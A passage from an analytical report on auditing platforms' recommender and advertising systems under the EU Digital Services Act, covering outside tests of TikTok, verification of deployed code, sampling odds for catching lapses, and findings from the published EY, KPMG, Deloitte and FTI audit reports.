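|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | 1 of 28 | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 86 of 509 | 154 of 240 | 12 of 326 |
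| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 19 of 214 | 214 of 233 | 82 of 333 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 28 of 307 | 82 of 93 | 4 of 473 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's paid ads comply with the ban. The results are consistent with that, but the three minors saw only 28 paid ads between them, compared with 515 for the adults. A profiling effect of 10 points, like the one for the adult interested in fitness, would be almost impossible to detect in 28 ads.

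The gaming result for minors is even in the opposite direction, with a 33-point effect that was statistically significant in the team's test. The team rightly discounts it because the numbers are so small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about an 8% probability of a result at least this uneven if interests made no difference. Both tests also treat each ad as independent evidence, although all seven came from one account.

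The evidence on promotional posts is much stronger. About nine in ten of those shown to each minor matched the account's interest, and most had no advertising label. The DSA counts a post as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so these posts fall outside the ban. An auditor could therefore correctly conclude that TikTok obeyed the ban even if it showed teenagers many promotions selected to match their interests.

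Solarova and colleagues describe this effect as five to eight times larger than the one for adults' paid ads, but that compares two different kinds of content. For promotional posts, the effect was also large among adults, at 60 to 87 points, compared with 84 to 93 among minors. The accounts had liked every matching video they saw, so TikTok would be expected to show them more. The researchers also couldn't see who had paid whom, so some of the unlabelled "ads" may have been ordinary reviews by enthusiasts.

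An auditor with access to TikTok's systems could answer the question about paid ads more directly. The company's logs should cover far more than 28 ads to minors, and the code should show whether the ad system receives data about their interests. Neither the test nor those logs would cover children who give a false date of birth, because TikTok would record them as adults.

### Whether outside access is enough

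In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that an examiner who can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs will miss too much. Harpenau and colleagues summarise the argument by noting that outsiders may not know which inputs to try. If the profiling setting fails only on Android phones in an A/B experiment, a tester with a desktop browser will never see the fault, but someone reading the code might. Examiners with inside access can also trace a result through each stage of the system to find where a problem starts. They can gather evidence that the system works properly, whereas outside tests are mainly useful for finding problems.

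Harpenau and colleagues reply that useful audits are possible even with restricted access, which is often the only kind available. One of their examples is a study by Chen and Tsai of products sold by both Amazon and another seller. When Amazon ran out of a product and only the other seller had it, Chen and Tsai could check whether Amazon's site recommended it less often. This comes close to an experiment, provided that nothing else affecting recommendations changed at the same time.

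The rest of their survey further supports Casper and colleagues. Many studies that observed marketplaces from outside could not establish what caused the rankings. All four studies in which researchers could directly alter a recommendation algorithm did establish causes, but three of them had help from people affiliated with the platforms. Harpenau and colleagues conclude that a platform's support can make results much more precise and more informative about causes.

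The access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion they want to draw. A single outside test can prove a company's statement false, as the study of TikTok's explanations did. A DSA auditor who wants to state with reasonable assurance that a company met its duty all year has to rule out faults nobody has noticed, which is rarely possible from outside. A company might also behave differently when it knows somebody is testing it.

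Companies can give outsiders more access without handing over personal data. In one design described by Harpenau and colleagues, the company runs trial posts through its algorithm for different demographic groups. It then adds random noise to the relevance scores to protect individuals and shares the overall distribution. Because of the noise, the test needs a sample about four times as large. Artificial user records are less promising because they gave unreliable results in at least some cases. DSA auditors have a legal right to the real data, so these methods matter more for other researchers.

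### Whether the inspected code is the code in use

An auditor who has read the code still has to check that the platform's servers run it. The auditor can start with the record of the build, the automated process that turns engineers' code into the program that servers run. A thorough record lists the version of the code, the tools used and a hash of the finished program. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from an entire file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.

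The auditor can rebuild the program from the inspected code and compare its hash with those of the programs on randomly chosen servers. This takes little work if the company's build process gives the same result every time, but many build processes don't without extra engineering. The auditor also has to check the trained models and the settings, which may be in separate files, because a company could run the inspected program with different ranking weights.

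A company can use a hash as a cryptographic commitment. For example, it can give the auditor the hash of a model in January and the model itself in June. If the June model's hash matches the one from January, the company has not swapped the model. This takes little computation and keeps the model secret until June, but it doesn't prove that the servers used that model. To check this, the auditor can rerun a random sample of logged requests through the model and see whether the scores match those in the log.

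Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that a score came from the model it committed to, while keeping the model secret. ZKAudit, a research system, extends the idea to training. The company commits to its training data and its model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and can then prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about either are correct.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, so a large platform could realistically provide proofs for only a small sample of its feeds. Because DSA auditors may already inspect trade secrets, the secrecy is less useful to them than to researchers or the public. A proof covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show that the company fed in all the right posts or that the user's screen displayed the result.

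Automated accounts can help with that last problem. An auditor could run some without telling the company which ones they are, record what appears in their feeds, and later request the logs for those accounts along with many others. The auditor could then compare the company's logs with an outside record of the same feeds, which auditors normally lack.

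## Auditing a system that keeps changing

An auditor who has confirmed that the servers run the inspected code knows what the platform was running that day. A week later the company may have replaced the model, changed the ranking weights or started showing some users a different version. The DSA requires a conclusion about the whole audited period, so the auditor has to judge many versions of the system, including some no longer in use.

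### What changes, and how fast

The most visible changes come from engineers who edit the code or its settings. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes how Facebook added emoji reactions to its like button in 2016 and later counted each one as five likes. Other things being equal, a post with 30 emoji reactions would then have outranked a post with 100 likes. The new weight was one of many, but critics blamed it for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and users then saw less problematic content.

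A model can also change while its code stays the same, so an auditor who compared only the code would miss the change. When a platform retrains a ranking model, the training program uses recent records of what users watched and liked to adjust the numbers inside the model so that it predicts that behaviour better. If many teenagers started finishing dieting videos last month, the new model might predict a 6% chance that a similar teenager will finish the next one, up from 4%.

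Even if the company froze the code and the model, the feed could shift. For example, people may upload more dieting videos in January. According to Meßmer and Degeling, TikTok first shows a new video to a small number of users, whose reactions help determine how far it spreads. A change in those users' tastes can therefore alter what other users see.

A/B experiments further complicate audits because a platform may run several versions of its system at once. If it runs ten experiments, each with two versions, and assigns users to them independently, it can produce 2^10 = 1,024 different combinations, and an auditor's test account gets one of them.

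Platforms publish little about how often they make these changes. Meta's figure of more than ten model launches a week is a rare exception. That rate would mean more than 520 launches a year, and the figure may not include routine retraining or changes to settings. X published code in January and May 2026 and new weights in August, but those dates don't show how many changes it made in between.

### Why a yearly opinion is hard to support

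KPMG faced this problem in its 2024 audit of TikTok. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering a feed to let users choose between them and change their choice at any time. KPMG wanted to check whether choosing an option had properly changed TikTok's recommendations throughout the period. It said it lacked the evidence "to assess all the changes made to the recommender systems", as quoted by Solarova and colleagues.

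Solarova and colleagues treat this as an admission that traditional audits are fundamentally unable to assess such systems over time. KPMG's words support a narrower conclusion, because they don't rule out that sufficient evidence could exist. TikTok may not have kept the evidence, or may not have handed it over, or there may have been too much of it to examine. KPMG also doesn't specify in the quoted sentence whether the changes were code releases, retrained models or experiments.

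According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged limits of this kind. Under the Audit Regulation, an auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why instead of grading the company, so these conclusions fit poorly with the regulation if a lack of evidence was the only reason for them.

EY began collecting evidence for its YouTube audit on 20 February 2024, according to the audit report that Google published. By then, 176 of the 278 days in the audited period had passed, so for those days EY depended on whatever records YouTube had kept.

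For simple duties, EY often combined a few direct checks with questions to management. For example, it looked at YouTube's contact page for regulators during its work and again at the end of the period, and management said it had made no significant changes to the relevant policies, processes or controls in the meantime. If the page had been missing for a week between the two visits, EY would not have seen this on either visit, but the monitoring log it also reviewed might have shown it.

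### The chance of catching a short lapse

Suppose the setting that turns off profiling fails for seven days in a row during a year. An auditor who tests it on one random day has a 7 in 365 chance of picking a bad day, and so misses the lapse 98% of the time. If the auditor draws n days independently, then:

chance of catching the lapse = 1 − (358/365)^n

If a lapse lasts seven days in a year, an auditor who tests on 12 days drawn at random, with repeats allowed, has about a 21% chance of catching it. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs ln(0.05) / ln(358/365) ≈ 154.7, or 155 draws. Never drawing the same day twice reduces the number to 127, which is still more than a third of the year.

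A regular schedule works much better for a lapse of this length, because an auditor who tests the setting every seventh day will test it once in any seven consecutive days. The advantage nearly disappears for shorter lapses.

| Days tested in the year | Chance of catching a seven-day lapse | Chance of catching a one-day lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random day | 2% | 0.3% |
| 12 random days | 21% | 3% |
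| 52 random days | 63% | 13% |
| 155 random days | 95% | 35% |
| Every seventh day | 100% | 14% |
| Every day | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who tests every Wednesday will never see a fault that appears only at weekends, and engineers may learn when to expect the test. Choosing a random day each week avoids both problems, but it catches a seven-day lapse only about 84% of the time, because the lapse usually spans two weeks and both tests can miss it.

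The table's figures also depend on a single test being enough to detect the fault on a day when it is present. If the fault affects only the 10% of users in one branch of an experiment, a single test account will usually miss it. The auditor would need 29 accounts on each test day to have a 95% chance of including an affected one, and 299 if the fault affected 1% of users. These numbers are correct only if the platform assigns test accounts to experiments in the same way it assigns real users.

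An auditor that catches the lapse might still reach the same conclusion. EY's materiality threshold, as reproduced in Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), requires a control to work for at least 95% of the period, so a control can fail on up to 18 days a year. A seven-day lapse would therefore pass unless EY considered it serious for some other reason. The European Commission requires auditors to document any limited period in which the company did not comply, but an auditor that considers the week within tolerance may not count it as non-compliance.

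Some lapses last for months. From January 2025 until the audited period ended on 31 May, some users of the Android Play Store app had no option in the app to report illegal e-books and audiobooks. Google said the option had been switched off by accident. Users could still report in other ways, including through a web form, and EY's conclusion was "positive with comments". Google restored the option in June. A weekly automated check for the option would probably have found the fault within days, if the test accounts were among those affected.

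### Controls over releases

Auditors can deal with constant change by examining how a company updates its system. After a second engineer approves a change and it passes the automatic tests, the company releases the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then extends it to everyone. The auditor selects releases from across the year and checks that each one went through all these steps.

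EY did part of this at YouTube when it examined the model that estimates whether a user is a minor. It read the policies requiring different people to approve and implement changes. It also inspected documents on the controls over changes and system access, and concluded that these controls had been in place throughout the period.

A random sample of releases is unlikely to include a single bad one. EY could raise its usual sample of 25 items to 60 when it had only one control to test. If one release out of 520 broke the profiling setting, a random sample of 25 would have a 4.8% chance of including it, and a sample of 60 an 11.5% chance. The auditor would do better to search the release list for every change to the code that handles users' histories and read all of them. To find changes missing from the list, the auditor can look for an approval for each program on the servers.

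A release control also covers some kinds of change much better than others.

| Kind of change | Record it can leave | Does a release control cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| New code or settings | Version history and approvals | Yes, if nobody can bypass the process |
| Retraining | The new model and the data behind it | Only if the company treats each retrained model as a release |
| Experiment | A list of which users had which version | Only if experiments need approval too |
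| Shift in users' behaviour | Logs of what users did and saw | No |

Even a properly approved change can do harm that the reviewers didn't foresee. In its report on YouTube, EY warns that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. It expressly gives no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, even though its opinion covers legal duties that depend on them.

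### Keeping old versions and replaying them

An auditor can reproduce a past feed if the company has kept good enough records. For a feed from 3 March, the auditor needs that day's code, trained model and settings, the user's group in each experiment, the posts that were available, and the user's history up to that moment. The auditor then runs the old system on these inputs and compares the scores with those logged at the time.

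Replay also lets an auditor test what influenced a past feed. For a user who had turned profiling off, the auditor can delete the viewing history from the inputs and run the system again. If the scores change, the history was still affecting the feed on 3 March.

Saving everything would be expensive, but a random sample may be enough. If a platform serves a billion feeds a day and saves one in a million, along with all the inputs that produced it, it keeps 1,000 a day. A seven-day lapse that affected everybody would leave 7,000 saved feeds, and a one-day lapse that affected 1% of users would leave about ten. The platform would have to save a larger share from small groups, such as minors who have turned profiling off.

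The European Commission lists logs and documents on a system's updates and versions among the evidence auditors can use, but the Audit Regulation doesn't expressly require companies to keep old models so that auditors can run them. Storing viewing histories for a long time also creates a privacy risk, and users may have deleted their posts or asked the company to erase their data. If the system orders some posts at random, auditors also need a record of the random choices to reproduce its results exactly.

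A replay can't show what users would have done with a different feed. An auditor might find that a model without the fault would have shown a teenager three dieting videos instead of nine. The teenager might then have watched other things, which would have changed the next model's training data. The further the auditor follows these effects, the more the auditor has to guess.

### Tests that run all year

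An auditor can record a system's behavior as it happens instead of reconstructing it later. Solarova and colleagues propose automated outside tests that run for weeks or months, and an auditor could run similar tests with the company's help. Each day, a program could repeat the test of the profiling setting, which compares accounts with opposite histories. The periodic verification of Meta's advertising system, described in a later section, applied a related idea.

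To compare results over time, the auditor has to keep the question the same. Meßmer and Degeling suggest breaking each broad risk into scenarios that name the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. One of their examples is a young adult in a personal crisis whose social media timeline shows too much content about self-harm. An auditor could run the same scenario every month and see whether the result changes after the platform introduces a new model or safety measure.

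Frequent tests produce false alarms. A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 18 a year even when the setting works perfectly. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would reduce this to about one a year, if the false alarms are independent, but the auditor could no longer confirm a one-day lapse.

Solarova and colleagues also admit that scripted accounts cover only a small part of what users do, and that other researchers often can't reproduce the results. They add that a redesign of the app can break the testing software, which leaves a gap in the record just when the platform has changed.

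### Assessing risks before a major launch

The DSA requires platforms to assess systemic risks before launching a function that is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In principle, this should lead to a new review when the last yearly assessment is most likely to be out of date.

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* gives TikTok Lite as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks this step. The app's rewards programme gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it from the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X that covers the same duty. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, one question is whether X assessed the risks of adding functions from its AI model Grok before launching them.

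The law doesn't define "critical impact", and the first auditors avoided defining it. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress (KPMG), Booking.com (Deloitte) and Google Search (EY) all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an extra assessment. Auditors also recommended training to help staff recognise such cases. They did not propose a threshold or suggest that a particular launch should have had an assessment. Albert points out that this largely leaves platforms to set the standard auditors will judge them by.

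A year later, EY recommended that Google change its template for these extra assessments to record whether the new function affected the service's overall inherent risk or its preparedness, and Google agreed. The change should make the assessments more useful to an auditor, but it still doesn't determine which launches need an assessment.

A company could set a numerical threshold, such as requiring an assessment whenever an experiment shows that a change would increase minors' exposure to a harmful type of video by more than 5%. An auditor could then check every experiment against the rule, and readers could argue about whether 5% is too high. But the experiment itself exposes people to the change. On a platform with 45 million users in the EU, a trial on 1% of them reaches 450,000 people before anyone has applied the rule.

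Small changes can also add up without any of them looking critical. If 100 successive changes each raise exposure to dieting videos by 1%, exposure ends up 2.7 times as high (1.01^100). To catch this, the company would have to compare the current system with the version it last assessed in full, rather than with last week's version. Retraining and changes in users' behaviour may never trigger a review, because they don't involve launching a function.

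The DSA doesn't require an auditor's approval before a launch, so the company decides on its own whether a new function is risky enough to need an assessment. The auditor normally examines that decision, and any assessment, afterwards.

### Company accounts change every day too

Solarova and colleagues argue that platforms are too unstable to audit through checks at single moments, even with better procedures. The team had documented a TikTok feature that explained recommendations, but it disappeared before they wrote their paper.

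Company accounts also change every day. A supermarket chain may record millions of sales in a year. Its auditor tests the controls over how the company records sales, samples entries from the whole year and gives an opinion on the year. EY's work at YouTube followed much the same pattern.

An auditor can reach a conclusion about a system's whole year without watching it all year, but only if the records stay the same, as invoices do in a financial audit. A platform's feed from March is gone by December unless somebody saved it, and the model that produced it may be gone too.

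How well the accountant's method works also depends on the duty. Complaint records are dated, so an auditor can work out months later how long each complaint took to handle. The profiling setting is harder to audit, but it relies largely on ordinary code that either passes a user's history to the ranking model or doesn't. If the release records show that nobody changed that code or the systems that supply it with data, an auditor can infer a good deal about March from a test in December. Saved feeds might have given KPMG much of the evidence it lacked on TikTok's options.

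A classifier that detects threats can become less accurate as people invent new slang, even if its code, model and settings stay the same. Release records won't show this decline, so the auditor has to measure accuracy repeatedly on fresh posts that people have labelled. Solarova and colleagues have the stronger case here, although they want outside tests to complement traditional audits, not replace them. Tests of a feed can't show, for instance, whether the company has organised its security properly.

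Both saved feeds and repeated measurements require the company to hire its auditor, or at least start keeping the records, before the audited period begins. EY started its audit of YouTube nearly six months into the period, too late to ask for a sample of feeds from the autumn.

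## What the published audit reports show

Very large platforms have published two full rounds of DSA audit reports, in late 2024 and late 2025, and part of a third. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 16 of 19 services (84%) received a negative overall opinion in the first round, and 19 of 23 (83%) in the second. KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work, because it is a DSA auditor itself and its clients in the first round were TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store. But its counts include every service that had published a report by December 2025.

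### Results of the first two rounds

A company that fails a single duty gets a negative overall opinion, so the conclusions on separate duties are more informative.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Separate duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Separate duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
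| Separate duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The last three rows leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

KPMG describes the change as steady improvement, and some of it probably is. For example, the share of negative conclusions on the duty to explain removals to affected users fell from 26% to 5%. But the group of services also changed. Four joined in the second round, including the adult site Stripchat, the only service to receive a fully positive opinion.

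Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round of audits, but it had the highest share of them in the second. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round reports, notes that Wikipedia's first auditor, Holistic AI, found it compliant with a rule on reporting templates before the templates had taken effect. Wikipedia's perfect first-round score may therefore be partly due to a lenient audit.

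In the second round, auditors were most critical of how platforms handle reports of illegal content. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report something what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. On the duty to prioritize reports from trusted flaggers, it rose from zero to 23%. On the duties covering recommender systems, it fell to zero from a range of 13% to 25%.

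Part of the explanation may be that reports leave dated records, so an auditor can prove that an answer came late. The recommender duties in KPMG's figures, Articles 27 and 38, mostly cover what a platform tells users about its ranking and which options it offers them. KPMG notes that many platforms still gave too little detail on how they weight factors. Article 27 requires platforms to give reasons for the relative importance of the main factors, so auditors could have treated this as a breach, but they only commented on it.

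Zornetta's totals look much more favourable than KPMG's, with no "not compliant" duties for 11 of the 19 services. That is hard to reconcile with 16 negative overall opinions, and Zornetta's table omits a failed duty at Zalando that the article describes elsewhere. The table probably lists some negative conclusions as "partly compliant". KPMG's figures are safer to use for counts, but Zornetta's article is more useful for understanding what the auditors found.

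### Errors that auditors caught

Zornetta looked mainly at whether auditors had checked the public reports in which platforms describe their content moderation. Some had done so effectively. Deloitte applied Zalando's own counting method to the company's internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. At Booking.com, Deloitte found errors in the total number of government orders about illegal products and in the breakdown by country.

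FTI Consulting found that X had left out users' grounds for complaints, which X blamed on the variety of reasons people gave. X had also published no error rates for its automated moderation. EY found that Meta had not reported when it stopped users from earning money on Facebook and Instagram. None of these checks required knowledge of machine learning, but outsiders could not have recalculated Zalando's figures without its internal data.

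LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its report. Deloitte could not work out another way to check the figures, so it reached no conclusion.

Platforms must send the European Commission's public Transparency Database a record of each moderation decision, with the reason. Few auditors systematically compared these records with the platforms' own reports. If a platform reports two million removals and the database contains 1.5 million, at least one figure is wrong or the two figures measure different things. Zornetta argues that auditors who check each disclosure separately will miss such contradictions.

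### The same rule on four platforms

Three other studies compare how auditors tested compliance with the same rule. Solarova and colleagues read about 180 pages of first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two team members read each report independently. For three rules, they recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, admitted limits and conclusion. Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), an analysis for Tech Policy Press, covers only the duties on recommender systems. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked a rule that mainly concerns influencers, which requires that users be able to label their posts as advertising.

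These studies can only show what auditors say they did. An auditor may have described a careful test in one vague line, or made a quick look at a screen sound like a test. Companies also remove confidential passages from the published reports. For example, Chapman wanted to compare what platforms meant by an "easily accessible" choice of feed, but TikTok had blacked out its definition.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
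|---|---|---|---|
| Users can choose how the feed orders posts | Compared the system's output before and after changing the options | Checked that users could find and change the options | Could not tell whether the options had worked all year |
| No profiled ads for minors | Said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows known minors no ads | Solarova and colleagues cite only a disclaimer on the wider duty to protect minors |
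| No ads targeted with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from approved categories | Noted who was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether banned keywords blocked an ad |
| Users can label paid posts | Found that the mobile app lacked an option available on the website | Inspected a sample of posts and the translations of the label | Lacked evidence on general IT controls and used other checks |

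The checks in the first row test different things. If a menu let users choose a chronological feed but the choice had no effect, the check at Facebook would pass it, while the one at YouTube should reveal the fault. Chapman considers the check at YouTube the strongest of those described, although EY didn't report how much the output changed. At X, FTI planned substantive tests of the recommender system but did not run them, citing a lack of resources.

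Solarova and colleagues point out that none of the methods in the third row can rule out indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" may reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. An auditor could look for this by comparing the people who saw an ad with the platform's users as a whole, but the comparison would mean handling the health data that the rule protects.

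According to Solarova and colleagues, KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not check something, while EY gave YouTube and Meta positive conclusions despite similar difficulties, which it said less about. If that pattern is general, companies are penalised for having frank auditors. But EY wrote three of the four reports and KPMG wrote the other, so the difference may come from the two firms' habits or from the platforms themselves.

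Annabell's comparison covered more auditors and found the same unevenness. All eight platforms passed, although the only procedure all eight audits shared was asking management or the staff responsible. Seven of the platforms had a labelling tool. Their auditors all opened it, and five checked whether other users could see the label. X had no such tool and relied on users to add hashtags such as #ad.

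Annabell found only one stated sample size, in the audit of LinkedIn, where Deloitte used a single video that demonstrated the tool. In the audit of Pinterest, EY appears to have described the labels on advertisers' paid posts and never mentioned the "paid partnership" label meant for influencers.

The rule does not specify how prominent a label must be or whether it has to work in the mobile app, and none of the auditors proposed a minimum. In response to the auditors' comments, YouTube agreed to add the missing option to its app, and Facebook agreed to list every place where the label should appear. FTI also recommended a label to X, but X refused, partly on the grounds that FTI had already given X a positive conclusion.

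### Small samples

Sekwenz and colleagues examined how the first 19 audit reports describe sampling. EY's reports were the clearest. EY usually sampled 25 items from groups of 250 or more, and a tenth of the items from smaller groups, with a minimum of five.

In the Snapchat audit, EY treated an error rate of 5% as the limit and used a sample of 25 items. If exactly 5% of all the items were wrong, a random sample of that size would contain no errors 28% of the time (0.95^25). EY can justify such a small sample if other evidence already makes a high error rate unlikely, but readers need to see that evidence before they can agree.

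KPMG said it took larger random samples for controls that carried more risk, but gave less detail. Deloitte set some sample sizes with mathematical models and others by its own judgment, without naming the models or explaining when it used each method. In its audit of Zalando, Deloitte tested 16 user reports against a 30-day limit. If one report in ten were late, a random sample of 16 would include no late reports 19% of the time.

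Holznagel saw no sign of large-scale testing in the first round of audits. EY wrote that it checked Facebook's duty to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission", and found that a confirmation went out automatically. It did not say whether it had tried different devices, languages or types of content. Under the NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal content, testers had sent platforms larger numbers of reports and observed the responses.

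### The clause that excludes algorithms

Under the heading "Inherent limitations", EY declines to give assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. It says it examined them only as far as needed to gather evidence about the legal duties. According to Holznagel, EY's other first-round reports contain similar statements, as do KPMG's on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

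The clause weakens EY's conclusions on some legal duties more than others, but it does not cancel them. One duty is to describe the main factors that determine what users see. EY compared YouTube's code and model documentation with the description in YouTube's online Transparency Center and found that they matched. The clause makes little difference here, because EY's opinion is about that match and not about whether the ranking model does what the engineers intended.

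EY's exclusion of how algorithms operate matters more for the option without profiling, because whether a user's history still affects the feed depends on how the algorithm operates. It matters most for systemic risks, because the auditor must judge whether the measures against them are effective. If YouTube changed its recommendations to show teenagers fewer dieting videos, an opinion that the change worked would also be an opinion on how the algorithm operates. A reader who finds both a positive conclusion and the exclusion can't tell exactly what EY is vouching for.

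EY's stated reason is that algorithms can be unreliable and may repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies that such suspicions are a reason to examine the algorithms more closely, and calls the clause a white flag.

EY probably also wanted to limit what it could be blamed for. Financial auditors similarly state that they give no opinion on a company's internal controls, even though they study those controls to plan their tests. If a recommender system later turned out to have harmed children, the clause would help EY argue that it had never vouched for the system.

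Excluding algorithms is a sensible precaution for an accounting firm, and it is harmless for a duty such as describing the main factors. But Holznagel's criticism is justified where the legal duty concerns the algorithm's effects. EY excluded all the algorithms, including any it tested, when it could have listed those it tested, described the tests and excluded only the rest.

### Duties under investigation

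Auditors also gave no conclusion on many duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Zornetta's table shows 19 such duties for AliExpress, 14 each for Facebook and Instagram, and six for TikTok. Facebook's included the handling of reports and complaints, manipulative design, the protection of minors and the assessment of systemic risks.

EY argued, as quoted by Holznagel, that the investigation might uncover significant evidence that Facebook was breaking the law, and that it therefore could not be sure it had enough evidence or understanding to reach a conclusion. ISAE 3000 allows a disclaimer in that situation, and the Commission may indeed hold documents or testimony that an auditor has never seen.

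Auditors may also have a more self-interested motive. An auditor who approves a company's conduct would look careless if the Commission fined the company for it soon afterwards, and a negative opinion could give the Commission evidence against the auditor's client.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving these duties out. Article 37 of the DSA contains no exception for them, and Holznagel considers three possible defences:

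- **Confidentiality:** the DSA lets companies remove sensitive passages from the published report, but this does not excuse the auditor from doing the work.
- **Lack of cooperation:** an auditor might have to stop if the company withheld information about the investigation, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully.
- **Self-incrimination:** companies have only limited protection against incriminating themselves. In Holznagel's view, any such protection should restrict the use of the evidence for fines and not the audit itself. The auditors did not raise this defence anyway.

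The strongest objection to EY's argument seems to be that the Audit Regulation requires tests when there are reasonable doubts. Holznagel argues that a formal investigation should count as a source of such doubts, which would mean that EY should have tested Facebook's complaint system more thoroughly because the Commission was investigating it. EY's argument is also too broad, since there might always be evidence that an auditor hasn't seen.

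FTI audited X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had opened a case on X's handling of those risks during the audited period. It reported that it had "not seen evidence" that X's risk assessments were robust and effective. An auditor can therefore report its own findings and leave the final legal decision to the Commission.

The problem continued in the second round. KPMG reports that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any individual duty but gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason. A reader comparing the three could easily conclude that X had done worst, although the results differed because the auditors treated open investigations differently. Such gaps can last for years. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital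 Services Act*, many of the investigations had been open since the first half of 2024.

### Systemic risks

When auditors reached a conclusion on systemic risks, they mostly checked how the company had assessed them. At YouTube, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind the scores for each risk's probability and severity. Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

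If a platform scores the risk of harmful dieting videos as two out of five, an auditor can check the procedure by confirming that the company applied its scoring rules and recorded a reason. The auditor can also check the substance by asking whether two is the right score, which might involve looking at how many such videos teenagers see, what researchers have found and what users have reported. The Audit Regulation calls for both kinds of check. But Holznagel admits that most of its detailed provisions are about how the company carried out the assessment, and this may have encouraged auditors to check only the procedure.

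KPMG's second-round figures show how much more easily auditors reached a clean conclusion on record-keeping.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

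The auditors' comments were largely about procedure. In the first round, they often noted that companies had no formal process for assessing risks, or lacked training and written procedures. A year later, most companies had a general framework, and auditors asked for better records of how companies assessed new products. They also wanted companies to link each risk mitigation to a measurable control, which would give later auditors something to test.

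KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad wording of the two articles, which leaves room for subjective interpretation, and calls for more guidance. That is a fair point, but auditors have sometimes judged equally vague rules on their substance. Article 25, for example, bans designs that deceive or manipulate users. In the second round, one auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion on this article because the platform used time-limited offers and infinite scroll, which loads new items as the user moves down the page.

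### The third round

Compact explains that, starting with the third round, auditors must also examine the promises companies made under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. In the second round, five of the seven platforms that had signed a similar code on hate speech included detailed results on it, but TikTok and X did not.

The Commission also published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, which give auditors a firmer standard than the law's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate measures". Under the guidelines, a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient. They are not binding and do not directly address the ban on profiled advertising, but they would make it harder for an auditor to rely on stated ages, as EY did at Facebook and Instagram.

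Scott and Jahangir (2026), who built a searchable library of the new documents, report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies had published only some of them by 1 December 2026. Most companies now compare their protection of minors with the Commission's guidelines. Meta says it has "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat has added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks.

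Several of the new risk assessments contain claims that an auditor could test. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. The figure does not show how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, but an auditor could estimate this by having people check a random sample of unlabelled videos. X acknowledges that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images, but X mostly discusses images made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only X's scoring procedure could miss that omission.

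Pornhub's third-round audit did address the substance of a safety decision. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

Pornhub's argument has some merit, since a visitor can easily switch to another site and a record of who watches pornography would be very damaging if it leaked. FTI still decided that Pornhub's measures fell short of the law, which is the judgment the DSA asks auditors to make. An auditor checking only procedure might have accepted the argument as a documented reason. But FTI had no power to enforce its judgment, and a year after its first negative finding Pornhub still had no site-wide age checks.

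## Audit opinions compared with regulators' decisions

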